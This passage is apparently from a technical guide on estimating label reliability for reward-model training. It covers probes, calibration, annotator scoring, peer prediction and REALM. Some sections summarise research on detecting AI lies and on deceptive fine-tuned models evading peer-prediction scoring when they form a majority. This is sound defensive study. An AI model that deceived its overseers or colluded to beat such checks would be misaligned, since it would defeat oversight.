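Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined the label-free loss with training on easy checked items, hoping that these items would rule out irrelevant features. The other pooled the scores of up to 256 different probes, weighting each probe by its agreement with the others or its success on easy items. Neither remedy worked reliably across the tests. The ensemble of PCA probes, for example, avoided the political trap but not the toxicity trap. The cluster-norm proposal, which groups similar pairs before adjusting them, gave no appreciable gain when the prompt included a professor's opinion.

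Unbalanced data is the easiest problem for the engineer to avoid. When a probe judges single answers from a good chatbot, most of the answers will be true. Having the probe compare two answers in shuffled order balances the data. This doesn't remove unanswerable items, because some pairs will contain two wrong answers or two equally good ones, and a confident estimate on those pairs is meaningless.

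### When the probe finds what people believe

Prominent features are a particular risk here because human opinion is one of them. Pretraining text covers what people think at least as thoroughly as what is true, and the two agree on most questions. A probe trained on such questions could be tracking either "this is true" or "people like this would say so", and an engineer can't tell which from its accuracy on them alone.

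A probe that tracks opinion would reward annotators who share a popular misconception. The political result is a version of this problem, since the method found a consistent point of view and treated it as correctness. Shrivastava and colleagues similarly see no strong reason to expect simple label-free methods to bring out from future models any knowledge that contradicts consistent and prominent human beliefs.

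Checked questions can reduce this risk if the engineer chooses them well. Adding more easy questions that everybody gets right won't help. A few dozen questions with popular wrong answers, like those in TruthfulQA, directly test whether the estimate follows the truth or common belief. The engineer wants an estimate whose errors differ from the annotators'. Mallen and colleagues note that such an estimate can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the annotators.

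### Trained lie detectors

Training on checked examples also has limits. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tried to teach models to recognize their own lies. They first asked a model a question neutrally to record what it believed. Then they put it under pressure, for instance by having it act as a company's spokesperson, and looked for answers that contradicted the recorded belief. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples across twelve such settings and eight model families.

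They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the kinds of lie and tested them on the other half. On the kinds used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a copy that hadn't been fine-tuned. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt. Most of the fine-tuned models' improvement came within the first 400 examples, and training on a mix of several kinds of lie didn't improve detection of new kinds.

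Their labels were doubtful in places. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them in a second check, and some of the supposed lies may have been role-play or confusion. Detecting a lie is also a different task from estimating a fact. Still, the result makes the numbers from the quirky models less encouraging. Mallen and colleagues' probes generalized from easy to hard questions within one task, while these detectors had to generalize across different kinds of deception and apparently learned the surface features of each kind. A probe trained on dates might fail in the same way when applied to drug interactions.

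Hopkins and colleagues also found that models were better at judging a transcript when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked "did you lie?" An engineer whose chatbot wrote the answers can likewise present them to the chatbot as someone else's work.

### Choosing a method and checking its calibration

An engineer with a moderate budget can sensibly start by prompting the strongest available model that hasn't trained on the file, which needn't be the model that will become the reward model. Asking about each pair in both orders and letting the model reason before it answers cost little compared with paying annotators, and any more elaborate method should have to beat that baseline. A probe is worth trying when the engineer can read the hidden states and has a few hundred checked answers on similar subjects. Bootstrapped prompting suits a pretrained model that does the task badly without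 examples. Contrast-consistent search and the full coherence search are harder to recommend because of the stress tests and the trouble with reproduction, though a second method is useful for finding pairs on which the estimates disagree.

The choice of method should be based on results from a trusted set. With 100 checked pairs, chance moves a measured accuracy of 80% by about 4 points either way, so the set can reveal a bad method but can't tell two good ones apart. It should include short true answers paired with long false ones, popular misconceptions, and some of the hard questions, even though those take more work to check. It should also include a few pairs with no better answer, where the estimate should be near 0.5. Canavan and colleagues warn that label-free methods can fail without anyone noticing, because people use them where they have no correct answers to compare with.

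An accurate estimate can still be badly calibrated. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the pairs to which it gives a probability of 0.8 have the better answer first. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores, so squeezing every probability towards 0.5 would leave it unchanged. The engineer has to group the trusted pairs by estimated probability and calculate the percentage in each group that have the better answer first. With 40 pairs in a group, that percentage is uncertain by about 6 percentage points, so five broad groups are more informative than twenty narrow ones.

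If the estimates are overconfident, Platt scaling can correct them. Mallen and colleagues used it for their label-free probes. It converts a score $s$ into a probability with two adjustable numbers:

$$p = \sigma(a s + b)$$

The engineer chooses $a$ and $b$ to maximize the probability of the trusted answers. For shuffled pairs scored in both orders, $b$ should be zero, so only $a$ has to be fitted. Suppose $s$ is the log odds of the model's estimate, and the model is right on only 80% of the pairs to which it gives 0.95. Then $a$ is about 0.47, and an estimate of 0.99 becomes 0.90.

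The engineer can't test $a$ on the same pairs used to fit it, so they have to hold out part of the trusted set for a final check. They should repeat that check for each subject and difficulty level. A correction fitted mainly on questions about easy dates will leave the model overconfident about obscure treaties, and an overall figure can hide this if the date questions outnumber the treaty questions.

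## Scoring annotators against the model's estimate

If the company restores the annotators' codes, the engineer can use the truth estimate to score all ten people on the original file. No two annotators answered the same question, but the model has an estimate for every question, so the engineer can compare each person's answers with the model's estimates.

### From agreement to reliability

An obvious score is the share of an annotator's labels that match the answer the model considers more likely. This agreement rate understates the reliability of good annotators, because some of the disagreements are the model's mistakes. To correct for that, let the model pick the better answer with probability $q$ and the annotator with probability $p$. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that neither of them favours whichever answer comes first. The agreement formula for two annotators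 then applies to the annotator and the model:

$$a = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Solving for the annotator's reliability gives

$$p = \frac{a + q - 1}{2q - 1}$$

If the model is right 80% of the time, an annotator who agrees with it on 74% of questions has a reliability of (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9. Agreement of 50% gives a reliability of 0.5, and agreement of 32% gives 0.2.

With 100 labels, an agreement rate of 74% has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.6 gives a standard error of about 0.07 for the reliability. The engineer has 1,000 labels from each annotator, which reduces the standard error of the reliability to between 0.02 and 0.03. The experts should agree with the model on about 77% of questions and the non-experts on about 56%, so the two groups should be easy to tell apart.

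The value of $q$ comes from the trusted set, and 100 checked pairs leave it uncertain by about 4 points. That alone could move an expert's estimated reliability from 0.95 to anywhere between 0.90 and 1.02, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. But an error in $q$ scales every annotator's estimated distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. The error matters more if the engineer uses the scores as weights.

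Epidemiologists use a more general version of this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade answers. For the engineer, let $q_1$ be the probability that the model agrees with a label when the label is correct, and $q_0$ the probability that it disagrees when the label is wrong. Then

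$$p = \frac{a + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

When the two accuracies are equal, this reduces to the earlier formula. They differ when the model tends to fail on the same questions as the annotator. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the estimate is unbiased if both accuracies are known. In practice, they have to be estimated from checked examples.

### Shared errors

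Suppose an annotator secretly gets their answers from a chatbot built on the same model. They make the same mistakes as the model, so they agree with it on every question but are only 80% accurate. An independent expert with a reliability of 0.95 agrees with the model on only 77% of questions, and so ranks lower.

The formula gives the copier a reliability of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, which is impossible. Agreement above $q$ should make the engineer suspicious, because independent errors can produce it only by chance. Such agreement can also mean that the engineer has underestimated the model's accuracy, especially if the trusted set is small. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected error rates for a film dataset fell below zero because one of the judge's accuracies was estimated from three labels.

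People often round impossible values to the nearest possible one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction in a study of peer review, sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable when chance has pushed a small number below zero, but rounding 1.33 down to 1 would make the copier look like a perfect annotator and hide the evidence against them.

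In milder cases, nothing in the estimate shows that it is wrong. An annotator with a reliability of 0.8 and independent errors would be wrong together with the model on 4% of questions. If they are both wrong on 8.5% instead, which is less than half of the model's mistakes, they agree on 77% of questions, and the formula gives the annotator a reliability of 0.95, the same as the expert's. With the accuracies fixed, each additional percentage point of shared errors also adds a point of shared correct answers, so agreement rises by two points. At $q = 0.8$, that raises the estimated reliability by 3.3 points.

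The same thing happens when the model and the non-experts share a habit. Suppose the non-experts know 20% of the answers, the model knows 60%, and both choose the longer answer when they don't know. The model is still right 80% of the time and the non-experts 60%, but they now agree on 72% of questions instead of 56%. The formula then gives the non-experts an estimated accuracy of 0.87. The experts still rank higher, but the gap falls from 35 points to 8.

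An engineer who suspects a length habit can calculate agreement separately for pairs where the model chose the shorter answer. In this example, the model chooses the shorter answer only when it knows that answer is right. The non-experts agree with it on 20% of those pairs and the experts on 95%. A real model's habits are less consistent, but a score that changes sharply with answer length is a reason to distrust the overall score.

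The engineer can use the trusted set for a more general check if its pairs come from the annotators' file. Of 100 checked pairs, about 30 should have wrong labels, and the engineer can compare the model's accuracy on those with its accuracy on the rest. If errors are independent, the two accuracies should be similar. For the non-experts with the length habit, the model is right on 93% of the pairs they label correctly and 60% of the pairs they label wrongly. With those two numbers, the general formula gives their true reliability of 0.6.

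Applying the same two numbers to everyone would be a mistake, because the model may be better at spotting one person's errors than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this with language models in place of annotators. Two large models graded the answers of two smaller ones, and Fiedler measured grading quality by the denominator of the general formula, $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's.

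Fiedler found that using one set of accuracies to correct both models' scores could reverse the comparison while making it look statistically secure. In a simulation where $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was more biased than the uncorrected one. The problem is worst when $J$ is small, because the formula divides by it. The variance of the estimate also grows with $1/J^2$, so if $J$ is halved, the engineer needs about four times as many labels for the same precision.

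In Jha's study, the model agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, which may be a case of this in preference data. At $q = 0.8$, a five-point difference in agreement would become an eight-point difference in estimated reliability, in the wrong direction. The invented experts are far enough ahead of the non-experts to still rank higher after an error of that size, but real experts may not be.

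### Carrying trust from easy questions to hard ones

Instead of scoring annotators, the engineer could keep only the labels that match the model's choice. If errors are independent, this keeps about 6,230 of the 10,000 labels, and about 90% of them are correct, up from 70.5% originally. But the filter removes every label that contradicts the model, even when the model is wrong. If the model has the date of a treaty wrong, the filter deletes the expert's correct label and keeps a non-expert's label that has the same wrong date.

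Scoring annotators avoids this because the evidence about a label can come from other questions. Suppose the model knows when the Suez Canal opened and many similar facts, and an annotator has a reliability of 0.9 on those questions. The same annotator also labelled a pair about an obscure treaty, on which the model's estimate is 0.5. If their reliability carries over, their label raises the probability of the answer they chose from 0.5 to 0.9. With pooled labels that are right 70% of the time on average, the same label would raise it only to 0.7.

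The difference is larger when the model favors the wrong answer. A label from an annotator with reliability $p$ multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by $p/(1-p)$. If the model gives that answer a probability of only 0.2, the odds are 1 to 4. A label from the annotator with reliability 0.9 multiplies them by nine, which raises the probability to 0.69 and makes that answer the more likely one. A pooled label raises it to only 0.37. The reward model can therefore learn a fact that the pretrained model had wrong, provided the engineer knows who gave the label.

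For measuring annotators, the questions on which the model is confident are the most valuable. If it is right on 95% of a set of questions, 100 labels on them measure a reliability of 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.04, compared with 0.07 when it is right on 80%. The engineer doesn't have to choose a cut-off. If $t_i$ is the calibrated probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice on question $i$, the engineer can look for the reliability that maximises

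$$\sum_i \log\big[p\,t_i + (1-p)(1-t_i)\big]$$

A question with $t_i = 0.5$ does not affect the estimate of $p$, because its term is the same for every $p$. Questions on which the model is confident have the most influence, so a confident mistake by the model counts heavily against an annotator who got the question right.

Very easy questions can be uninformative for another reason. If everyone knows the answer, experts and non-experts get nearly the same score. The best questions for comparing annotators are ones the model answers confidently and correctly but people often get wrong, such as questions about popular misconceptions the model doesn't share.

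### When skill does not carry over

An annotator with a reliability of 0.95 on well-known dates may do much worse on treaties. One simple description of this comes from GLAD, a method from 2009 that Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, summarise. It gives each annotator a skill $\alpha$ and each question an ease $\beta$, and sets the probability of a correct label to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

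An expert annotator who is right 95% of the time when $\beta = 1$ has a skill of 2.94, but their reliability is only 0.68 on questions with $\beta = 0.25$. A non-expert's reliability falls from 0.6 to 0.53. The expert still ranks higher, but an engineer who kept using 0.95 would trust the expert's labels on hard questions far too much.

GLAD uses a single measure of skill for each annotator, so a better annotator is better at everything. Real expertise is often narrower. In *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019) simulated narrow experts, who were always right about one category and much less reliable elsewhere, and a broad expert, who was right about 95% of the time in every category. One task was to sort 5,452 questions by the type of answer required. Only 86 of them concerned abbreviations, so an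 expert on abbreviations would look mediocre overall.

Li and colleagues address this by estimating a separate reliability for each annotator on each item. One neural network predicts the correct label from the text, and another uses the text and the annotator's code to predict whether that annotator will be right. Training alternates between estimating the true labels and updating the networks. They report that this identified the least reliable annotators better than existing methods did. However, the method has many more quantities to learn than one with a single score per person, and they found it needed good starting estimates, such as labels from a majority vote or from Dawid-Skene. The engineer's original file has only one label per question, so it can't supply those, but the model's estimates might work instead.

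An easier approach is to calculate each annotator's reliability separately by subject and by the model's confidence, using the right $q$ for each group. If an expert scores 0.95 where the model is right 95% of the time and 0.94 where it is right 80% of the time, the engineer has some reason to expect a good score on harder questions too. If the second score were 0.75, the engineer would have reason to discount the expert's labels on hard questions.

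The check becomes weaker on hard questions, where the engineer most needs it. When the model is right 65% of the time, 300 labels still leave a standard error of about 0.09 in the estimate of an expert's reliability. When the model is guessing, the denominator is zero and agreement gives no information about the annotator's reliability. The engineer then has to check some hard answers independently or have several annotators label the same hard questions.

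### Learning the estimate from the annotators' own labels

Scoring people against a model is older than today's language models. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) deals with a file like the engineer's, with linked labels and one label per item. The standard form of Dawid-Skene fails on such data because annotators never label the same item and so can't disagree, which leads it to estimate that every annotator is perfect.

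Their models started with no relevant knowledge, so they trained an image classifier on the raw labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They used these predictions to fill in each worker's error table, calculated how probable each answer was given the label and the worker who supplied it, and retrained the classifier on those probabilities. Two rounds of this were enough. The method works when wrong labels are scattered, because the classifier then learns the pattern in the correct labels, and its predictions differ more often from the labels of workers who guess.

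In one experiment, 100 simulated workers, each either always right or guessing, labelled photographs in ten categories. With one label per image, the method came close to a version that knew every worker's true error rates. For a fixed budget, labelling many images once was better than labelling fewer images several times, even when only about a fifth of the workers were reliable. The theory behind this result supports single labels under a stricter condition, when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

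The improvement was smaller with real workers. Khetan and colleagues trained models to recognise objects using the original crowd labels for MS-COCO, a large image collection. With all nine labels per image, their method scored 0.451 on a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms, where higher is better. Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.447, majority voting 0.433, and training on the correct labels 0.512. Their method's lead over Dawid and Skene's method and majority voting was larger with fewer labels per image.

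CROWDLAB also scores annotators against a classifier. It combines the average probability that the classifier gives to an annotator's labels with the annotator's agreement with a consensus. Two people who depart from the consensus equally often can therefore get different scores, and the higher score goes to the one whose unusual labels get higher probability from the classifier. Goh and colleagues report that it outperforms Dawid-Skene and GLAD on image data. The method needs some items with several labels to set the weights of the classifier and each annotator.

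Both methods train the classifier on the annotators' labels. CROWDLAB predicts each item's label with a copy of the classifier that wasn't trained on that item, but the copy can still learn a habit that most annotators share, which raises their scores. A pretrained model used without further training can't pick up the habit from these labels.

### A committee of reward models

An engineer could also use estimates from other developers' reward models. Yeh and colleagues measured how often a committee of eight such models agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF, then asked three people to judge 160 of the pairs again, with the added options "both are good" and "both are bad". Among the pairs where the whole committee and most of the three people rejected the original label, 64% had been mislabeled through a plain mistake. In one, a user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked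 for other activities, but the original annotator preferred the reply that suggested board games again.

Other disagreements arose because both answers were harmful or irrelevant, or because people wanted different things from a helpful answer. Yeh and colleagues' source-aware cleaning therefore reverses only the 7% of labels that all eight models in the committee reject. In the harmlessness data, it deletes pairs where only one to three models support the label, since both answers are often bad. It keeps everything else, including pairs that people disagree about because their tastes differ.

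A Llama model trained on the cleaned data matched or beat one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. The accuracy gain is harder to interpret because each model seems to have been tested on its own version of the test set, so the gain may only reflect that the committee's corrections made the test labels easier to predict.

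A later comparison casts doubt on reversing labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, though not source-aware cleaning. Deleting every label that more than half of six reward models rejected gave the best average scores on all four. When they reversed those labels instead, the score on PKU-SafeRLHF was 3.2, compared with 6.3 for the uncleaned data. They examined 50 of the rejected pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Reversing the label on such a pair doesn't help when neither answer is good.

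Those scores came from another reward model, which may favor the same kinds of answers as the committee. When GPT-4o compared the answers instead, the same method came first on only one of the four datasets. Yeh and Li also point out that they had no correct labels, so they couldn't measure how many errors each method found or how many good labels it discarded.

Eight reward models also provide less evidence than eight independent judges. In Yeh and colleagues' study, each level of partial agreement, including an even split, accounted for more than 5% of pairs. Eight independent models that were each right 90% of the time would split evenly on fewer than one pair in 200. The models evidently had trouble with the same pairs, either because those pairs were hard or because neither answer was better. Combining the models' votes can cancel out one model's peculiarities, but it can't correct a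 misconception that all eight learned from similar training data.

Neither study scored annotators. If each label were linked to the person who gave it, an engineer could score annotators by averaging the committee's votes over each person's labels. The engineer could then keep a high-scoring annotator's labels even where the whole committee disagrees with them.

### Peer prediction

All these methods reward annotators for agreeing with a model or a committee, so someone who knows more than the judge loses points when they disagree. Peer prediction instead rewards the annotators whose answers help most in predicting what the others will say.

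Qiu, Carroll and Allen's slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* illustrate the idea with a puzzle about how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, though three seems obvious. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say three, while the people who say three don't expect anyone to say four. An organiser who can't solve the puzzle could therefore identify the better-informed person by checking who can predict the others' answers.

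The full method, which Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to language models, doesn't ask the participants to make predictions. A separate model, often a much smaller one, does the predicting. It estimates the probability of participant $t$'s answer $A_t$, then reads participant $s$'s answer $A_s$ and estimates the probability again. Participant $s$ earns

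$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the participant earns about 0.92; if it falls to 0.1, they lose about 0.69. The method repeats this for every pair of participants and every predicting model, then adds up the results.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which were based on predictions from a model with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on direct judgements by a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

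Peer prediction detected deception better when the predicting model was much weaker than the participants. Direct judging did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

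However, detecting deception differs from detecting mistakes. Across individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 for a half-billion-parameter predictor but −0.16 for a seven-billion-parameter one. When a seven-billion-parameter model judged answers directly, the correlation was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations tend to be low because correctness has only two values. They also compared average scores with average accuracy within broad fields. The correlation was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge, the field closest to the engineer's questions.

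The method also has mathematical guarantees about incentives. If all participants and predicting models start with the same beliefs about how people's answers are related, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by answering dishonestly when everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium pays anyone more on average. A second theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided they come from the same population and the differences are bounded. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and predictors. These results describe how people would behave if the score determined their pay. The engineer's annotators have already given their labels, so the theorems don't guarantee that a high score identifies a reliable annotator.

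The theorems also don't cover groups that act together. With a seven-billion-parameter predictor and four participants, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones whenever they made up at least half of the group. With a much smaller predictor, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Seven non-experts who believe the same popular myth would support each other's answers in much the same way, even without colluding.

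The engineer couldn't use peer prediction on the original file because the method needs several answers to each question. It also works best with written reasoning. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the models' answers typically ran to 300 words or more, and nearly all of the score came from the reasoning, which a click on one of two answers doesn't provide. The method might be worth trying on a future batch in which several annotators explain their choices, although the tests covered only language models.

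### Grouping labels by partial traces

If the annotators' codes cannot be recovered, the engineer can still try to group labels by clues such as row order or delivery batch. The agreement formula works for any group of labels and gives the group's average reliability. Some training methods also use an annotation's position in a record as a stand-in for the annotator.

Suppose the annotators worked through a queue and the file preserves its order. The engineer can cut the file into 200 blocks of 50 rows and calculate the model's agreement with each block. If the company shuffled the rows before delivery, every block will be a similar mixture of annotators, and the agreement rates will centre on 62%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance alone. If each block is the work of one person, the expert blocks will centre on 77% and the others on 56%, and the standard deviation across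 all blocks will be about 12 points. To test whether the order contains any information, the engineer can shuffle the rows many times and check whether agreement varies more across the real blocks than across the shuffled ones.

A large spread doesn't prove that the batches differ in their annotators. If one batch is about treaties and the model is right on only 65% of its items, an expert will agree with the model on about 64% of them. An engineer who used $q = 0.8$ would estimate the expert's reliability at 0.73. The engineer should compare batches on similar subjects or measure $q$ separately for each subject.

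Grouping errors pull the scores towards the average. If 80% of the labels in an expert's group are the expert's and the rest come from non-experts, the group's reliability is 0.88. A non-expert's group with the same proportion of stray expert labels has a reliability of 0.67, so the gap shrinks from 35 points to 21. Merging an expert and a non-expert with equal numbers of labels gives both of them 0.775, so the engineer trusts the expert too little and the non-expert too much.

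Splitting one person's work into two groups does less harm than merging two people's work into one. The reliability estimate for each half is still right on average, and its standard error grows only by a factor of about 1.4. When the traces are ambiguous, smaller groups are therefore safer than larger ones, but they can be too small. With blocks of ten rows, each reliability estimate would have a standard error of about 0.2, and luck would account for much of the highest scores.

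The engineer can allow for luck by calculating how likely each block is to come from an expert. If 30% of the blocks come from experts, a block of 50 that agrees with the model 36 times has about an 82% chance of being an expert's. With 33 agreements, the chance is only 20%. This calculation assumes that each block has a single author and that the reliabilities of the two kinds of annotator are known, so real probabilities should be less extreme.

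Any trace the engineer uses has to come from something other than the model's agreement with the labels. An algorithm that groups labels by whether they agree with the model will only seem to have found a perfect annotator and a hopeless one. The engineer will then throw away the group that disagrees, which includes the experts' corrections.

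## Training a reward model on labels of uneven reliability

Once the engineer has a reliability score for each annotator, or a probability that each label is correct, they can drop doubtful labels from training, give them less weight, or replace them with corrected probabilities.

### Dropping, weighting and correcting

Dropping the seven non-experts removes 4,200 correct labels but only about 9% of the information in the file. A label that was always right would supply one bit of information about which of two answers is better. By this measure, an expert's label supplies about 0.71 bits and a non-expert's about 0.03, so the experts' 3,000 labels hold the other 91% or so. If the non-experts were right 80% of the time, dropping them would lose nearly half of the information. Dropping them also loses all 7,000 questions they labelled, including any subject that no expert covered.

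In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA discarded about half of the ratings it collected. It gathered three to five ratings of each answer, kept the three that agreed most, and removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. It then removed pairs whose helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart on a five-point scale. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though keeping the ratings that agree most raises that figure automatically. A 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on the remaining 10,000 or so pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The same model scored 66.1% when trained on an older dataset with one rating per answer. The newer dataset also has better answers, so filtering doesn't account for the whole difference.

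Weighting keeps every label but multiplies its loss by a number. A natural choice is $2p - 1$, which gives an expert's label a weight of 0.9, a non-expert's 0.2 and a guesser's zero. A low weight reduces a label's effect on training, but the label still favours the same answer. Its loss keeps falling as the score gap in favour of that answer grows, so a reward model that can memorize individual pairs may eventually fit even a wrong label with a weight of 0.2.

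Correcting replaces the label with a probability $w$ that it is right, and the loss becomes

$$-w \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-w)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. This loss is lowest at a finite gap, which is 2.9 points for $w = 0.95$ and 0.4 for $w = 0.6$. Below 0.5, it favours the answer the annotator rejected. No data is lost, but a mistaken probability can do more harm than a mistaken deletion. If a correct label gets $w = 0.2$, training aims to score the false answer 1.4 points higher.

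The table uses the file in which non-experts choose the longer answer when unsure. It shows how much higher a short true answer scores than a long false one if the reward model can detect only truth and length. In the last column, the engineer has mistaken one expert for a non-expert and one non-expert for an expert.

| Treatment of the labels | Lead of the short truth, scores right | Lead with two annotators swapped |
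|---|---|---|
| All labels count equally | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Drop the non-experts | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Weight by $2p - 1$ | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Correct, using reliability alone | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Correct, using reliability and a truth estimate | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The last row assumes a truth estimate that gives 0.8 to its preferred answer on every pair, is right 80% of the time, and makes errors unrelated to length. Corrected labels produce smaller leads partly because they are less certain, so the drop between columns is more informative than the size of the lead. Dropping annotators works best when the scores are right, because it removes the labels affected by the length habit. Correction with a truth estimate loses least when the scores are wrong, because the estimate still provides evidence about each mis-scored annotator's labels.

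### REALM

If each label carries an annotator's code, the engineer can also learn the reliabilities during training. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat every label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess. With $K$ possible labels, the probability that annotator $a$ gives label $y$ to question $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x, a) = \beta_a P_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_a}{K}$$

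where $P_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $\beta_a$, between 0 and 1, is the annotator's expertise. Training adjusts the model and all the expertise values together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, with a larger step size for the expertise values. It needs no correct answers and only one label per question.

Ghiasvand and colleagues describe $\beta$ as the probability that a label is correct, but under the formula, an annotator who guesses between two possible labels has $\beta = 0$ and is still right half the time. If the model predicts the truth, $\beta$ equals $2p - 1$, so it should again be 0.9 for an expert and 0.2 for a non-expert.

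The mixture weights each label by the probability that it came from knowledge rather than a guess:

$$\frac{\beta_a P_\theta(y \mid x)}{\beta_a P_\theta(y \mid x) + (1-\beta_a)/K}$$

If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.9, the weight is 0.94 for an expert and 0.31 for a non-expert. If the probability is only 0.1, the weights fall to 0.64 and 0.05. A label that contradicts the model therefore still counts if it comes from an expert, but is almost ignored if it comes from a non-expert. If the engineer already knew every $\beta$, this loss would give the short truth a lead of about 2.0 points in the file with the length habit.

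Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, a family of language models with 80 to 780 million parameters, on four text-classification datasets labeled by real annotators. The table gives test accuracy for the 250-million-parameter model. "Ordinary" means training on the annotators' labels unchanged, and the last column is for training on correct labels.

| Task | Ordinary, one label per item | REALM, one label per item | Majority vote, all labels | Dawid-Skene, all labels | REALM, all labels | Correct labels |
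|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7% | 92.4% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Toxic comments | 63.7% | 67.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| Film reviews | 84.2% | 87.0% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Emotions | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% | 70.2% |

The columns with one label per item are closest to the engineer's original file with the codes restored. The gains are probably larger than an ordinary project would see, because the researchers built each pool from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels. REALM made no real difference on the emotions data, which trained raters of similar skill had labelled.

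A simulation on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, shows more directly how a model's own knowledge can help. One simulated annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time, so most of the labels were wrong. Ordinary training brought the largest model's accuracy down to 26%, while REALM reached 76%, close to the 78% from training on correct labels. Each question had only one label, so the labels alone could not have produced this result. The improvement presumably came from what the model had learned in pretraining. The advantage has limits, since the middle-sized model scored 65% with two unreliable annotators but only 44% with nine.

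REALM is less dependable on questions with two possible answers, such as preference pairs. On PIQA, it estimated the good annotator's expertise at 0.28, when the formula implies 0.8, although it ranked the annotators correctly. The result also depended on the step size for the expertise values. The middle-sized model scored 42% with a step size of 0.1 and 66% with 0.5. An engineer would need a trusted set to find out which step size works. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not test REALM on preference pairs.

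### Reliability-guided preference optimization

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* needs several labels per pair as well as annotator codes. Its method, reliability-guided preference optimization, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss but scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began. The same treatment of labels could therefore work for training a reward model, although the paper doesn't test that.

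The method converts each annotator's judgement of a pair into one of three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. The Dawid-Skene procedure then estimates a three-by-three error table for each annotator and the most probable label for each pair. An annotator's reliability is the average of the diagonal entries in their table. The method drops pairs whose most probable label is a tie.

The remaining pairs are weighted by how far reliable annotators agree. The method leaves out individual tie votes, adds up the reliabilities behind each answer, and converts the totals into shares $P_A$ and $P_B$. It then calculates

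$$s = 1 + P_A \log_2 P_A + P_B \log_2 P_B, \qquad \tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big)$$

and multiplies the pair's loss by $\tilde{s}$. With four equally reliable annotators and the default $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split 0.59 and an even split 0.5. The formula therefore never reduces a contested pair's weight to much less than 57% of a unanimous pair's. That limits how much a wrong reliability score can do through the weights, but also how much a right one can help. On a file with one label per pair, every pair would count as unanimous, so the weights would do nothing.

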